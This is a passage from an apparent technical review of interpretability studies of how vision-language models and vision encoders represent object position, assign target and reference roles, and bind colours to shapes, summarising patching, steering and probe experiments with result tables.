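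They compared the vectors of the same object word as target and as reference, and averaged the differences to get a direction for role. Since the target usually comes first in a question, they also used questions that begin with the reference, such as "Relative to the green triangle, is the blue square on the left or right?" Averaging over both phrasings separates role from order of mention. Reversing the role direction on the two object words weakened the model's preference for the correct answer more than random directions did.

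Strengthening the role direction slightly improved models' answers about photographs of pairs of household objects. The share of questions answered correctly in both their original and reversed versions rose from 70.6 to 73.9 percent in LLaVA-1.6 and from 69.1 to 72.3 percent in Pixtral. Song and colleagues chose the layer and strength on synthetic scenes, so the gains do not come from tuning on the photographs. A model can thus make a binding error in this task even when both spatial IDs are correct, because it can assign them to the wrong roles.

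### Height and depth in LLaVA

The grid of spatial IDs has no axis for depth. To test how LLaVA-1.5-7B answers questions about depth, Kang and colleagues steered an object word up or down. The IDs that made "above" more likely and "below" less likely also made "front" more likely and "behind" less likely. The model seems to use the vertical axis for both height and depth.

The reason for this pairing is unclear. In most photographs, more distant objects on the ground appear higher in the image, which would instead associate "above" with "behind". Kang and colleagues also projected the four words onto the spatial axes, but they describe the result inconsistently. Their text pairs "above" with "behind", while the figure caption pairs "above" with "front", which matches the steering results. They tested only this model for the confusion and suggest that its training data or architecture could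 be responsible.

### Training with a spatial-ID loss

If spatial IDs help a model answer correctly, training it to form clearer ones should improve its accuracy. Among the 11 models, those more accurate on COCO-Spatial were also easier to steer. This correlation could have other causes, so Kang and colleagues tested the idea by fine-tuning Qwen2-VL-2B on synthetic images.

The model's own ID for each image was the vector of the object's word minus the average of that vector over a group of 15 images showing the same object in different places, as in the extraction. An extra loss at layer 11 trained the model to make this ID point in the same direction as the correct one. A control model had only the ordinary loss for predicting the answer. For both models, training changed only the MLPs in the last six blocks of the vision encoder.

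| Training steps | Accuracy without the extra loss | Accuracy with the extra loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77% | 77% |
| 800 | 83% | 83% |
| 1,600 | 84% | 84% |
| 2,400 | 85% | 88% |
| 3,200 | 85% | 91% |

The accuracies are for COCO-Spatial photographs, which differ from the training images. The gap appeared only after the ordinary loss had fallen below 0.01, when the synthetic answers provided little further training signal for either model. The spatial-ID loss was still falling, from 0.41 at 1,600 steps to 0.33 at 3,200, so it still provided a training signal.

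The comparison does not show that spatial IDs were the best target for that signal. The extra loss gives the model the object's exact cell, whereas the ordinary loss gives it only the answer to a question, so training the model to predict the cell's coordinates directly might have worked as well. It is also unclear whether the extra loss raises the highest accuracy the model can reach. Kang and colleagues write that both models peaked at about 90 percent and that the loss made learning faster, but elsewhere they describe a gain of 6 points over the level where the control stopped improving.

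### Whether image tokens stop mattering

Kang and colleagues conclude from the mirror experiment that image tokens stop influencing the answer after the middle layers. This appears to conflict with the feature retrieval heads that Assouel and colleagues describe, which read colours and shapes from image tokens in the last third of Qwen2-VL's layers. Cui and colleagues provide further evidence against a general version of the claim. In the same model, they swapped the location information between vertical strips of image tokens on the left and right, without changing the colours in each strip. Swapping as late as layer 24 of 28 still changed the model's answer about a square's colour.

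The difference between the questions explains much of this conflict. To answer "Is the dog to the left or right of the cat?", the model needs only the two locations, and once these are on the words it no longer needs the image. To answer "What colour is the square on the left?", it must first work out the location and then get the colour from the image.

Salazar and colleagues compared questions about recognising objects with questions about spatial relations. They patched the activations so that the image tokens and the text tokens held conflicting information, then checked which the answer followed. When the model had to recognise an object, its answer matched the image tokens for 100 percent of synthetic images and 97 percent of natural ones. When it had to judge a spatial relation, its answer mostly matched the text tokens. The type of image also made a difference when the task was to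 locate an object, as models used the image tokens directly for synthetic images but relied on the text tokens for natural ones.

The wording of the question may also affect when the image tokens lose their influence. In the colour experiment by Kang and colleagues, the question contained the colour words, so the model could attach information from the image to them before it reached the last token. It could not do this with a question that names no colours. If this difference matters, the image tokens should lose their influence earlier for "Is the square on the left red or blue?" than for "What colour is the square on the left?", even with the same image and model.

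## Whether the position signal comes from the vision encoder or the language model

The vision encoder could compute an object's location and pass it on in the image tokens. The language model might also work out the location itself, because its position embeddings differ from one image token to the next. Cui and colleagues designed their experiments to separate these possibilities. They conclude that both sources exist and that the vision encoder's signal is stronger in most of the models they tested.

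### Three objects in a row or column

Cui and colleagues used images of three coloured squares, coloured shapes or everyday objects, evenly spaced in a row or a column. Each question named the middle object and asked about a neighbour, as in "The color of the square to the left of the green square is". They tested Qwen2-VL-7B, Qwen2-VL-2B, Qwen3-VL-8B, Gemma-3-4B and Pixtral-12B. Pixtral answered 55 to 63 percent of the questions correctly, and the others at least 96 percent. A fourth set of images joined pairs of photographs from What'sUp, a collection of household objects in controlled arrangements.

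In Qwen2-VL-7B, patching the last token transferred the object's position in the row at layers 20 to 22 and its colour from layer 23. Position transferred at earlier layers than colour in all five models and all four image sets, although the layers differed. The transition fell in layers 18 to 21 of 28 in Qwen2-VL-2B and layers 22 to 25 of 36 in Qwen3-VL-8B. The last token comes after the whole image and the question, so these patches cannot show which part of the network computed the position.

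### Order in the background tokens

Cui and colleagues also looked for order information earlier, before the language model processes the image tokens. They trained linear probes on the connector's output to label each object token as belonging to the first, second or third object. After training on 90 images, the probes were almost perfect on 30 new ones.

They then applied the probe to background tokens, which were not in its training data. For three squares in a row, the probe gave the background above and below each square the same label as that square, so the labels formed vertical strips. The table shows the average probability that probes trained at different encoder layers assigned to a square's label, first on the background in the square's column and then on all tokens outside that column.

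| Encoder layer | Gemma-3-4B, same column | Gemma-3-4B, elsewhere | Qwen2-VL-7B, same column | Qwen2-VL-7B, elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| 10 | 0.76 | 0.23 | 0.74 | 0.25 |

Gemma's encoder adds an absolute position embedding to every patch, so the strips are there from the start. Qwen2-VL's encoder uses rotary embeddings, so the strips form only over the first five to ten layers.

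The strips alone are weak evidence that the background encodes the order of the objects. The squares were always in the same three columns, so a probe could succeed by reading the column number. It would then give every token in a column the same label. Diagonal arrangements produced diagonal strips, but a probe could also produce those by combining row and column numbers.

Cui and colleagues addressed this with their two shifted layouts. If the squares fill places 1, 2 and 3 in one layout and places 3, 4 and 5 in the other, the square in place 3 is third in one and first in the other. A probe that was trained on both layouts but could read only absolute place would label the order of at most five of the six squares correctly, or 83 percent. Gemma's probe scored 81 percent at encoder layer 0, close to that limit, and 99 percent at layer 10. In Qwen2-VL-7B, accuracy rose from 23 percent to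 almost 100 percent over the same layers. Both encoders must therefore combine information from several objects.

Absolute location remains in the vectors too. When Cui and colleagues trained a probe on one layout and tested it on the other, its accuracy never exceeded 10 percent in Gemma or 60 percent in Qwen2-VL-7B.

### Patching objects and patching strips

Cui and colleagues next tested whether the model uses the location information in the strips. In an example with three squares, the target image shows red, green and blue from left to right, and the source image shows them in reverse order. They replaced the tokens of the target's red square with those of the source's red square, and did the same for blue. The colours stay where they were, but the red square's tokens now carry location information from the right side, and the blue square's from the left. If the model uses this information,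 its answer when asked for the colour to the left of green should change from "red" to "blue".

Replacing the whole strips reliably changed the answer of Qwen2-VL-7B, both at the input to the language model and in every layer up to layer 24, but replacing only the squares' own tokens did not do so at any layer. Results were similar for the other kinds of image.

A square fills 4 of the 144 image tokens in Qwen2-VL-7B. The strips are four tokens wide, so a full-height strip has 48 tokens, and two cover two thirds of the image. The comparison shows that the squares' tokens are not enough, but not how much of the background the model needs. Replacing each strip's background without its square would help to answer that. Saravanan and colleagues similarly found that edits in LLaVA-OneVision worked best with a wide border around each object.

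Results from two models depart from this pattern. In Gemma, replacing the strips at the encoder's output did not change answers about columns of objects. In Qwen3-VL-8B, replacing the strips at the language model's input had no effect, but replacing them from layer 1 onwards had one. Cui and colleagues still trace the signal to the encoder, because Qwen3-VL-8B adds more encoder features in its first layers, and an edit at the input does not change those.

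In Pixtral, replacing the strips worked only in layers 8 to 17, and the effect was weak for most columns of objects. Cui and colleagues infer that Pixtral's language model builds the order with little help from the encoder, which may explain the model's low accuracy.

### Removing order from the image tokens

To see what the language model can do alone, Cui and colleagues removed information about the objects' order from the image tokens. They replaced each square's vectors with those from an image of a single centred square of the same colour, and the background vectors with those from an empty image. The colours remained, but the encoder's vectors no longer showed which square was on the left. The table gives accuracy before and after this edit.

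| Model | Squares | Shapes | Everyday objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 100% → 60% | 100% → 62% | 100% → 43% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 100% → 62% | 100% → 51% | 96% → 19% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 98% → 57% | 99% → 64% | 99% → 54% |
| Pixtral-12B | 55% → 41% | 55% → 78% | 63% → 42% |

The large accuracy drops in the Qwen and Gemma models show that they depend heavily on the encoder. Pixtral lost accuracy on two tasks but gained 23 points on the third, which is consistent with it relying less on the encoder.

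Cui and colleagues compare the remaining accuracy with a chance level of 33 percent, since each image has three objects. All but one of the scores are above that level, which they take as a sign that the language model compensates. But the question names the middle object, which is never the answer, so a model that rules it out and guesses between the other two would score 50 percent. Qwen2-VL-7B's 60 percent is only 10 points above that, and several of the other scores are no higher than 50 percent.

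Patching provides better evidence that the language model can recover the order. In the edited images, Cui and colleagues again swapped only the squares' own tokens between runs. This had not worked reliably in ordinary images, but now it changed the models' answers in layers 11 to 20 of Qwen2-VL-7B, 12 to 23 of Qwen3-VL-8B, and 8 to 17 of Pixtral. If the models had only been guessing, a swap in these middle layers should not have redirected their answers.

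The squares' vectors all come from the middle of an image, so the language model probably recovers the order from the tokens' positions in its input. In Gemma, the background may also contribute, because patches of an empty image still receive their own absolute position embeddings. The rebuilt position signal is on the object tokens, much as ordering IDs in text-only models are on the entity words.

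The patching test required pairs of images that the weakened model still answered correctly, and few were available. In a version with diagonal arrangements, between 18 and 46 of the intended 100 pairs remained. Some combinations of model and direction had none.

### Relative and absolute position in the two sources

Cui and colleagues reused the shifted layouts to find out which kind of position each source of the signal encodes. Suppose the target image shows red, green and blue squares in places 3, 4 and 5, and the question asks for the colour of the rightmost square, which is blue. In the source image, the row is reversed and shifted left, so blue, green and red are in places 1, 2 and 3. The experimenters replace the strips of the two outer squares with the source strips of the same colour.

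| Square | Place before | Order before | Place after | Order after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 3 | first | 3 | third |
| Green | 4 | second | 4 | second |
| Blue | 5 | third | 1 | first |

If the model compares absolute positions, the answer should change to "green", which is now furthest to the right. If it uses the order in the row, the answer should change to "red", which now comes last.

Replacing the encoder's vectors gave both answers a substantial probability, so the encoder's signal is partly absolute and partly relative. When Cui and colleagues repeated the test on the order that the language model had rebuilt, almost all the probability went to the relative answer. This agrees with the relative code that Assouel and colleagues found at the last token of the Qwen models, although the encoder could also have supplied the relative part of that code. Because the test used three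 squares in a line, it cannot distinguish "third in the row" from "to the right of the others".

### Mirroring only the position code

Replacing strips changes everything that the vectors contain. *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* (November 2026) isolates position by leaving every pixel unchanged and giving the patches different position numbers. In an encoder with W columns, a patch in column w receives the number

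w′ = W − 1 − w

so that in a grid of 16 columns, numbered from 0, a patch in column 2 is processed as if it were in column 13. The study compares the model's answer with its answer to a photograph that has really been mirrored.

On left-right questions from the CV-Bench benchmark, the two answers agreed 93.2 percent of the time in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 89.6 percent in Qwen3-VL-4B and 84.3 percent in InternVL3-2B. Without the edit, they agreed between 6 and 20 percent of the time. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, almost all of the effect came from the four encoder blocks in which every patch can attend to every other, mainly the last of the four.

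The study made the same edit inside the language model, mirroring the column numbers of the image tokens, and it had hardly any effect. On questions that each model answered correctly for both the original and the mirrored photograph, at most 2.8 percent of answers changed. Reversing the order of the tokens within each row, while each token kept its position number, changed at most 2.9 percent of answers in any of the three model series.

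The test of column numbers is weak for Qwen2.5-VL because its language model encodes columns with very slow rotations, so mirroring an image 36 tokens wide changes no angle by more than 0.0062 radians. In InternVL3-2B, the angles changed by 0.32 radians on average, but the answers stayed the same.

The high agreement for the encoder could partly reflect disturbance rather than mirroring, because with only two possible answers, any disturbance that changes the answer looks like a successful mirror. Shifting the column numbers by half the grid changed 78 to 84 percent of the answers. Random rearrangements are a better test because some reverse the order of the two objects and others keep it. Those that reversed the order changed 19 to 31 percentage points more answers than those that kept it, so order has an effect beyond that of the disturbance.

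On What'sUp questions, which have four options, mirroring the encoder's columns changed 72 to 95 percent of the answers from one side to the other in the models tested. This also suggests a real change of side. But the edit does some damage, since it also lowered the two Qwen2.5-VL models' accuracy in counting objects by 16 to 18 points.

The study also removed all of the encoder's column information. Accuracy on left-right questions fell to 48–50 percent, which is chance. Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-2B still answered a few questions correctly for both versions of a photograph. Mirroring the language model's column numbers and token order together changed about 30 percent of those answers. These results are consistent with the backup that Cui and colleagues describe, but suggest that it contributes little to accuracy.

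### Local and distributed position codes

Cui and colleagues found that editing object tokens alone was not enough to redirect an answer. Assouel and colleagues, however, redirected answers by editing only the keys of the patches that show each object, and concluded that position IDs are local to those patches. Both groups tested Qwen2-VL-7B with objects that fill four image tokens, so neither the model nor the size of the objects explains the difference. The remaining possible explanations are differences in the strength of the edit, the component edited and the task.

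Edit strength is an unlikely explanation for this model. Doubling the strength of the published key edits might have overwhelmed a conflicting signal from the background, but the edits in the preprint by Assouel and colleagues also worked without doubling.

How the choice of edited component affects the result is less obvious. Keys only affect which tokens receive attention, whereas Cui and colleagues replaced the whole residual stream of the object tokens. Later keys are computed from the residual stream, so replacing it at layer 20 should also change the object's keys in layers 21 to 28. If those keys alone determined which location the model reads a colour from, the replacement should have worked. One difference is that Cui and colleagues replaced the vectors at a single layer, so attention in later layers could bring the original location back from unedited background tokens. Assouel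 and colleagues edited the keys again in each selected layer, which made the change harder to undo.

The tasks also differ. Assouel and colleagues asked for the colour of a named shape, which the model can find from one object. Cui and colleagues asked about the neighbour of a named object, so the model had to relate several locations and could have used the background to do so. The task plausibly changes which tokens a model relies on, as Salazar and colleagues found when they compared recognising objects with judging spatial relations. However, the last token of Qwen2-VL-7B already encodes the right place in layers 20 to 22. After that, both tasks require the model to look up the colour at a known place, yet Cui and colleagues still had to replace whole strips.

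The disagreement therefore probably comes from some combination of differences in the edited component, the repetition across layers and the task. Applying both kinds of edit to both kinds of question in Qwen2-VL-7B would separate these factors. The disagreement may also be smaller than it looks, because the blog post that repeated most of Assouel and colleagues' experiments did not get similar results for the key edits.

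The two findings are compatible if position information is present both on the objects and around them. The edits to the keys show that changing the object patches can be enough to redirect an answer, but not that the background lacks position information. In the preprint, Assouel and colleagues also swapped position vectors in the values of object patches in layers 5 to 15, which significantly affected the answers. So the object patches supply location information that the model uses, even if other tokens supply it too.

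### All image tokens, object boxes and strips

*Who Is Left of Whom?* (September 2026) compares the same kinds of activation patch in LLaVA-1.6, InternVL3.5 and Pixtral, using questions such as "Is the blue square to the left or right of the green triangle?" Song and colleagues ran the models on pairs of images in which the two objects trade places, and copied activations from one run to the other. They did this for all the image tokens, for the tokens inside the boxes around the two objects, or for the tokens in strips through those objects.

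Copying all the image tokens in the early layers restored the original answer almost every time. Copying the strips worked less well, and copying only the boxes worked worst. Strips therefore also work better than objects on another task and in two more model families, although this experiment again replaced whole residual vectors.

The strips also left out much of what the models use. The table shows how often a patch from the altered image reversed a correct answer, averaged over all layers. These averages understate the effect at the best layer because they include late layers, where image tokens no longer matter.

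| Model | All image tokens | Object boxes and strips |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 62.9% | 34.0% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 69.1% | 11.6% |
| Pixtral-12B | 51.2% | 5.1% |

In InternVL3.5 and Pixtral, the unpatched tokens were usually enough to preserve the original answer. Location information in these models may therefore extend well beyond the strips. Alternatively, a partial patch may create two conflicting layouts, with the model's answer following the larger unedited area.

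### Locating two objects and assigning their roles

Besides locating the two objects, the model has to know which is the target and which is the reference. Song and colleagues express the comparison as a score:

score = (h_target − h_reference) · v

Here h is the vector at the word for each object, minus the average for objects with the same colour and shape. The vector v is the direction from left to right. If the dog's value along v is −2 and the cat's is 1, the score for the dog relative to the cat is −3, which means "left". The score for the cat relative to the dog is 3, which means "right". The sign of this score predicted the correct relation with high accuracy in all three models, while directions at right angles to v predicted it at close to chance.

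To test the roles separately, Song and colleagues left the image unchanged and swapped the two objects in the question, which also reverses the correct answer. Patching the image tokens had no effect, as expected, because they come before the question and are identical in both runs. Patching both object words at once restored the original answer.

The role direction on the object words had its strongest effect in early to middle layers. Strengthening it also improved results on COCO photographs, without new tuning. The share of questions that models answered correctly in both original and reversed forms rose from 87.7 to 91.1 percent in LLaVA-1.6, from 93.9 to 94.8 percent in InternVL3.5, and from 81.4 to 83.6 percent in Pixtral. The gains are small, partly because the models already did well, but they show that the encoder's position signal is not the only limit on accuracy.

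Ordinary accuracy can hide failures of either kind. On What'sUp photographs, LLaVA-1.6-Mistral answered 88.9 percent of single questions correctly. It was correct both before and after the change in 81.0 percent of cases when the roles were swapped, and in 78.3 percent when the objects traded places. The gap was much wider for Vicuna, a text-only language model that Song and colleagues tested on written descriptions of synthetic scenes. Vicuna scored 50 percent by almost always answering "left" or "above", but it never answered both questions in a pair correctly.

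*Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* finds a similar pattern in mistakes about photographs. When the study swapped the two objects in questions that the models had answered incorrectly, the models gave the same answer in 64 to 93 percent of cases. A model that had only confused left and right should have changed its answer. A failure to assign the roles would explain this, but so would a failure to find one of the objects. The model might also ignore the reference and report only which half of the image contains the target, which would give "left" for both objects if both are in the left half.

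## What the vision encoder records about which features belong together

The model has to treat the four image tokens filled by a red square as one object to give the square a single position ID. Colour and location are not enough to determine this grouping, because a block of four red patches could also show two narrow red rectangles side by side. If the model wrongly included a patch of the blue circle in the group, the square's ID would be associated with both red and blue. Cui and colleagues traced most of the position signal to the vision encoder, and several studies have looked for the grouping there too.

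### A probe for patches of the same object

Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, trained a probe that takes the vectors x and y of two patches and estimates the probability that they show the same object:

P(same object) = σ(xᵀWy + b)

The matrix W and the number b are learned, and σ converts the result to a value between 0 and 1. The probe is quadratic because it multiplies entries of x by entries of y. Suppose one entry is 1 for patches of the square and −1 for patches of the circle. The product is 1 for two patches of the same object and −1 for two patches of different objects. A linear probe can only add the entries, which gives 2 or −2 for the same object and 0 for different objects, so no single threshold separates the two cases.

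The probes were trained on ADE20K, a set of photographs with outlined objects. Always answering "different" would be correct for 72.6 percent of the pairs.

| Encoder | What it learned to do in training | Best accuracy | Depth of best layer (0–1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Small | match different views of an image | 86.7% | 1.00 |
| DINOv2-Base | same | 87.5% | 0.82 |
| DINOv2-Large | same | 90.2% | 0.78 |
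| DINOv2-Giant | same | 88.8% | 0.77 |
| CLIP | match images with captions | 84.2% | 0.39 |
| MAE | fill in hidden patches | 82.9% | 0.65 |
| Supervised | name the main object | 76.3% | 0.13 |

A simple threshold on the distance between the two vectors reached 77.2 percent, 13 points below the best probe. In DINOv2-Large, the quadratic probe also did better than probes that compared the patches' object classes, which suggests that the vectors contain more than object class.

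### Shuffling the signal

To see what happens without the signal, Li and colleagues used the probe to extract a binding vector from each patch at layer 18 of DINOv2-Large. They shuffled these vectors among the patches, or moved each one towards the average for its object. Then they retrained classifiers to divide the image into regions and measured how well the predicted regions overlapped with the correct ones.

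| Edit | Overlap, regions by category | Overlap, regions by individual object | Loss on the encoder's training task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.1% | 35.1% | 0.618 |
| Half the vectors shuffled | 41.0% | 31.4% | 0.659 |
| All the vectors shuffled | 39.2% | 28.2% | 0.675 |
| Moved halfway to the object's average | 44.9% | 36.4% | – |
| Replaced by the object's average | 43.6% | 37.0% | – |

Shuffling the vectors reduced the overlap by a fifth for individual objects and by a ninth for categories, which is expected if the vectors encode which object a patch belongs to. But shuffling any informative part of the activations could reduce the overlap, and Li and colleagues do not report a control that shuffles other directions. The averages improved the overlap for individual objects, but the researchers calculated them from the correct outlines, which gave the classifiers part of the answer.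 They acknowledge that they have not shown a causal link between object binding and performance on other tasks.

### Nearness, category and individual objects

Two random patches of the same object are usually close together, so a probe can score well without linking distant ones. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, measured how the probe's estimate depends on the distance d between two patches of the same object:

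P(same object | d) ≈ a · exp(−d/λ) + c

The first term decays with distance at a rate set by λ, leaving c. In DINOv3-Large, the probability for objects of at least 64 patches fell from 0.74 when patches were less than three apart to 0.50 when they were more than 22 apart. The curves for smaller objects were similar, and CLIP showed the same decline.

The probe also wrongly joined patches of two different objects 12 to 13 points more often when the objects shared a category, even after Singal matched the pairs for distance. The 90 percent figure therefore overstates how well the probe would group the patches of a large object or separate two similar neighbouring objects.

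As an extreme case, Li and colleagues tested an image with two identical red cars. The probe distinguished the cars in the middle layers but increasingly merged them in later ones. Only position can distinguish identical patches. Two patches with the same content and the same position code have the same query, key and value, so attention gives them the same output. Grouping therefore depends on position, and a position ID also depends on grouping. The encoder can avoid this circularity by using the positions of individual patches to form a group and then giving the group one location.

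*Objects as Addresses* (2026) describes how attention could record which features belong together. The study compared pairs of patches within one object with pairs from two objects of the same category, matched for distance and direction. For each measure, it reports the chance that a random same-object pair scores higher than a random different-object pair, where guessing gives 0.5. In eight encoders, the similarity of the patches' residual vectors gave only 0.55 to 0.63. Measures based on queries, keys or attention in selected heads gave 0.62 to 0.81.

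In these heads, patches of one object tend to attend to the same region of the image. The study summarises where patch i attends by an average location:

μᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ pⱼ

Here pⱼ is the location of patch j and Aᵢⱼ is the attention from patch i to patch j. In DINOv2, two identical copies of a zebra had different average locations. Moving one copy shifted its average location but barely changed the other's. This happened in layer 10 of 12, so late layers can still separate identical objects, even though Li and colleagues' probe merged them.

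The study also edited the query at one patch on person A so that its spatial part matched that of the query at a patch on person B. Across 215 photographs, the head's attention shifted from A towards B, while random edits of the same size left it largely unchanged. Later heads still attended more to A, so the edit redirected one head without changing which person the network as a whole linked to the patch. A location shared by all of an object's patches resembles a position ID, but these experiments do not show that a language model reads it.

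### Continuous contours and simpler cues

People tend to see parts as one object when their edges form a continuous line, which Gestalt psychologists call continuity. *I Walk the Line* (Tartaglini and Lepori, 2026) tested whether encoders also use this cue. The images showed two identical blobs or two identical curves, 5 to 12 pixels apart. Tartaglini and Lepori trained quadratic probes on intact images, then tested them on new intact images and on scrambled ones. They scrambled an object by either rotating its patches or shuffling them among the places the object occupied. Both edits break the outline but keep the patches in the same area.

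| Encoder | Blobs, intact | Blobs, scrambled | Curves, intact | Curves, scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 98.7% | 87.2% | 97.3% | 80.7% |
| MAE | 99.0% | 87.3% | 95.3% | 79.2% |
| CLIP, 16-pixel patches | 91.3% | 81.3% | 89.9% | 80.5% |
| Supervised, 16-pixel patches | 95.5% | 84.7% | 89.4% | 77.7% |

The scrambled scores are for whichever edit left accuracy higher. Guessing would give about 50 percent, so most of the accuracy remains without a continuous outline. The two objects look the same, so similarity does little to separate them, and nearness is the most likely remaining cue. Continuity contributes at most 6 to 17 points across the seven encoders tested. It may contribute less, because the probes were not trained on scrambled images, and that alone could have lowered their scores.

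Tartaglini and Lepori also found attention heads that respond to continuity. They slid one patch of an outline out of line and measured how much attention its neighbours gave it. In some heads, mostly in the first four layers, attention peaked when the outline joined up, compared with a control in which they rotated the patch. When they replaced the outputs of the five most sensitive heads with their averages, probe accuracy generally fell more on intact images than on scrambled ones. However, they highlight the layer with the clearest difference in each model and describe the result as somewhat preliminary.

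The supervised encoder and MAE do much better here than on the photographs. The evidence on MAE is particularly inconsistent. Li and colleagues report 82.9 percent in their main comparison but describe MAE as close to the baseline in an appendix caption. Singal found a signal near chance in the one MAE layer tested, whereas *Objects as Addresses* reports some of its strongest results in MAE's attention heads. An encoder's apparent ability to bind therefore depends on the images and on which part of the encoder is probed.

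### A definition of binding information

Knowing that four patches belong together is not the same as knowing that they show a red square. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, define binding in terms of features. They describe each scene with two lists of yes-or-no entries. The feature code F records whether each feature is present ("red", "square"), and the object code O records whether each combination is present ("red square"). Binding information is the amount that a representation Z reveals about the object code:

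I(O; Z) = H(O) − H(O | Z)

H(O) is the uncertainty about the object code before seeing Z, measured in bits, and H(O | Z) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. To exclude what Z reveals about the features alone, they subtract the feature information:

I(O; Z | F) = I(O; Z) − I(F; Z)

Suppose an image shows either a red square and a blue circle or a blue square and a red circle, with equal probability. The feature code is the same in both cases, so knowing it leaves one bit of uncertainty about the object code. A representation contains that bit of binding information if it records which color goes with which shape, but contains none if it lists only the four features.

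Huang and colleagues train probes to predict the object code and use the probes' average loss to estimate H(O | Z). This loss cannot be lower than the true value, so a weak probe makes the binding information look smaller than it is.

### The summary token and the spatial tokens

Many encoders produce a summary token, one vector for the whole image, and a spatial token for each patch. Huang and colleagues compared the two in DINOv2-Large, using images of 18 objects that combined six colours and six shapes. The uncertainty about the object code was 39.9 bits.

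| Tokens | Probe | Binding information | Share of the total | Share beyond features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | linear | 5.7 bits | 14.3% | 0.8% |
| Summary | quadratic | 17.9 bits | 44.9% | 37.9% |
| Summary | four-layer network | 19.4 bits | 48.5% | 42.4% |
| All spatial tokens | attention, then quadratic | 36.8 bits | 92.2% | 94.1% |

The best probes identified the colours and shapes in an image about equally well from either source, but the summary token lacked much of the information about how they combined.

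A likely reason is that a single vector has to record which of 64 possible objects are present, whereas a spatial token only has to describe its own part of the image, where an object's colour and shape occur together. The attention probe learns how much weight to give each token. When the object was present, one of its patches almost always received the highest weight.

Michalkiewicz, Baktashmotlagh and Balakrishnan (2026), in *Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models*, show how the information is lost when a summary is a plain average. If a change to an object affects M of N tokens, then

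change in the average ≈ (M/N) × average change in the affected tokens

If an object covers 4 of 729 tokens, averaging over all the tokens shrinks the change to about half a percent of its original size, and every other object still affects the average.

One test used the encoder SigLIP and images in which 10 to 50 other objects surrounded a target object. A classifier had to name the target's colour and shape both in the original image and after the target had exchanged features with another object. Guessing would succeed 2.8 percent of the time. Classifiers succeeded 3.5 percent of the time with the average of SigLIP's tokens and 3.2 percent with its summary vector. A classifier that used a learned attention query to select among the same tokens succeeded 93.5 percent of the time, close to the 99.3 percent for a classifier given the target's location.

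Overlap between objects also reduces the binding information in a summary. Huang and colleagues raised the camera so that objects hid less of each other. When they combined the summary token with the average of the spatial tokens, the share beyond features rose from 45.0 to 58.7 percent as the camera rose. Singal found no clear effect of occlusion on same-object pairs of patches after matching for object size. Occlusion may therefore harm the summary more than the grouping of patches, although the two studies used different images.

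### Errors in reading the spatial tokens

Models such as LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL pass the spatial tokens to the language model, so a poor summary token does not explain their binding errors. Even if the spatial tokens contain the correct bindings, the language model could retrieve the wrong features from them. For example, when the question is about the square's colour, an attention head might give most of its weight to the circle's tokens and retrieve blue. A better encoder would not necessarily prevent this error.

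Michalkiewicz and colleagues found evidence on photographs that accuracy depends on how a classifier selects information from the tokens. They asked about the colours of two objects of the same category, such as the upper and the lower of two animals, and counted a pair of answers only if both were right. Accuracy was 4.3 percent with averaged tokens, 17.0 percent when the question determined the attention query, and 33.0 percent when the classifier received the object's location. They attribute much of the remaining failures to noisy labels and objects with several colours, so we cannot tell from these failures whether the tokens lacked the information.

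The 92 percent figure shows that the encoder preserves binding information in a form that a fairly simple probe can extract, but it does not show that the encoder itself binds features. The original pixels already contain all the binding information, and Huang and colleagues prove that no later processing can add to it. Because the objects in their images do not overlap, the probe may succeed just by finding the right patch and reading its colour and shape.

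Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a trained probe may also extract information that the language model never uses. One could collect images that a vision-language model describes incorrectly and test whether a probe finds the right bindings in their image tokens. If it does, the language model may be failing to use those bindings correctly, and redirecting its attention to the correct object should correct the answer.

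## Identifiers created by symbols drawn on the image and by pointing

If a model uses position IDs to find an object's features, making positions easier to tell apart should help it bind features to the right objects. Researchers have tried this without editing activations, either by drawing labelled regions on the image or by training the model to write an object's coordinates before describing it.

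### Lines and symbols on the image

Izadi, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Structures Helps Visual Reasoning*, drew three horizontal lines across each image, numbered the four rows and told the model to scan the image row by row. In flat synthetic scenes with 10 to 20 objects, GPT-4o's counting accuracy rose from 12 to 39 percent and Qwen2.5-VL-7B's from 6 to 41 percent. On photographs, GPT-4o gained 6 points and Qwen2.5-VL lost 2.

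In a separate counting test, removing the row numbers but keeping the lines lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 32 to 19 percent, close to the 17 percent for unmarked images. For finding a particular coloured shape, however, the lines alone provided most of the benefit.

Members of the same group then studied what the labels change inside the model. In *Uncovering Grounding IDs*, Hasani, Izadi and colleagues (2025) labelled the four rows with &, #, $ and @, symbols with no natural order. They put the same symbols in the prompt and asked the model to list the objects under the headings "Row &", "Row #" and so on.

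They propose that the model gives every token associated with a symbol a shared vector, which they call a grounding ID. These tokens include the image tokens in the symbol's row and the words that describe that row. In the notation of the additive model, this would be

activation of an object's tokens = f(object) + g(symbol of its row)

Suppose a red square is in row & and a blue circle is in row @. When the model writes "Row &:", attention can use the vector for & to find the square's tokens and retrieve "red" and "square" from them. A grounding ID belongs to a region, unlike the binding identifiers in earlier experiments, which belonged to single objects. Several objects in the same row share an ID, so it narrows the search to that row but cannot determine which colour goes with which shape within it.

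### Attention and similarity

Hasani and colleagues first compared images with and without added lines and symbols in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Each image contained 15 different coloured shapes, and each shape filled one image token. In layers 22 to 27, the words describing the objects in a row attended mostly to that row's image tokens, and the lines and symbols strengthened this pattern. They also made the vector of an object's image token more similar to the vectors of the words for it. The vectors of a symbol in the image and the same symbol in the text were even more similar. InternVL3.5-8B and Qwen2.5-VL-3B showed the same attention pattern.

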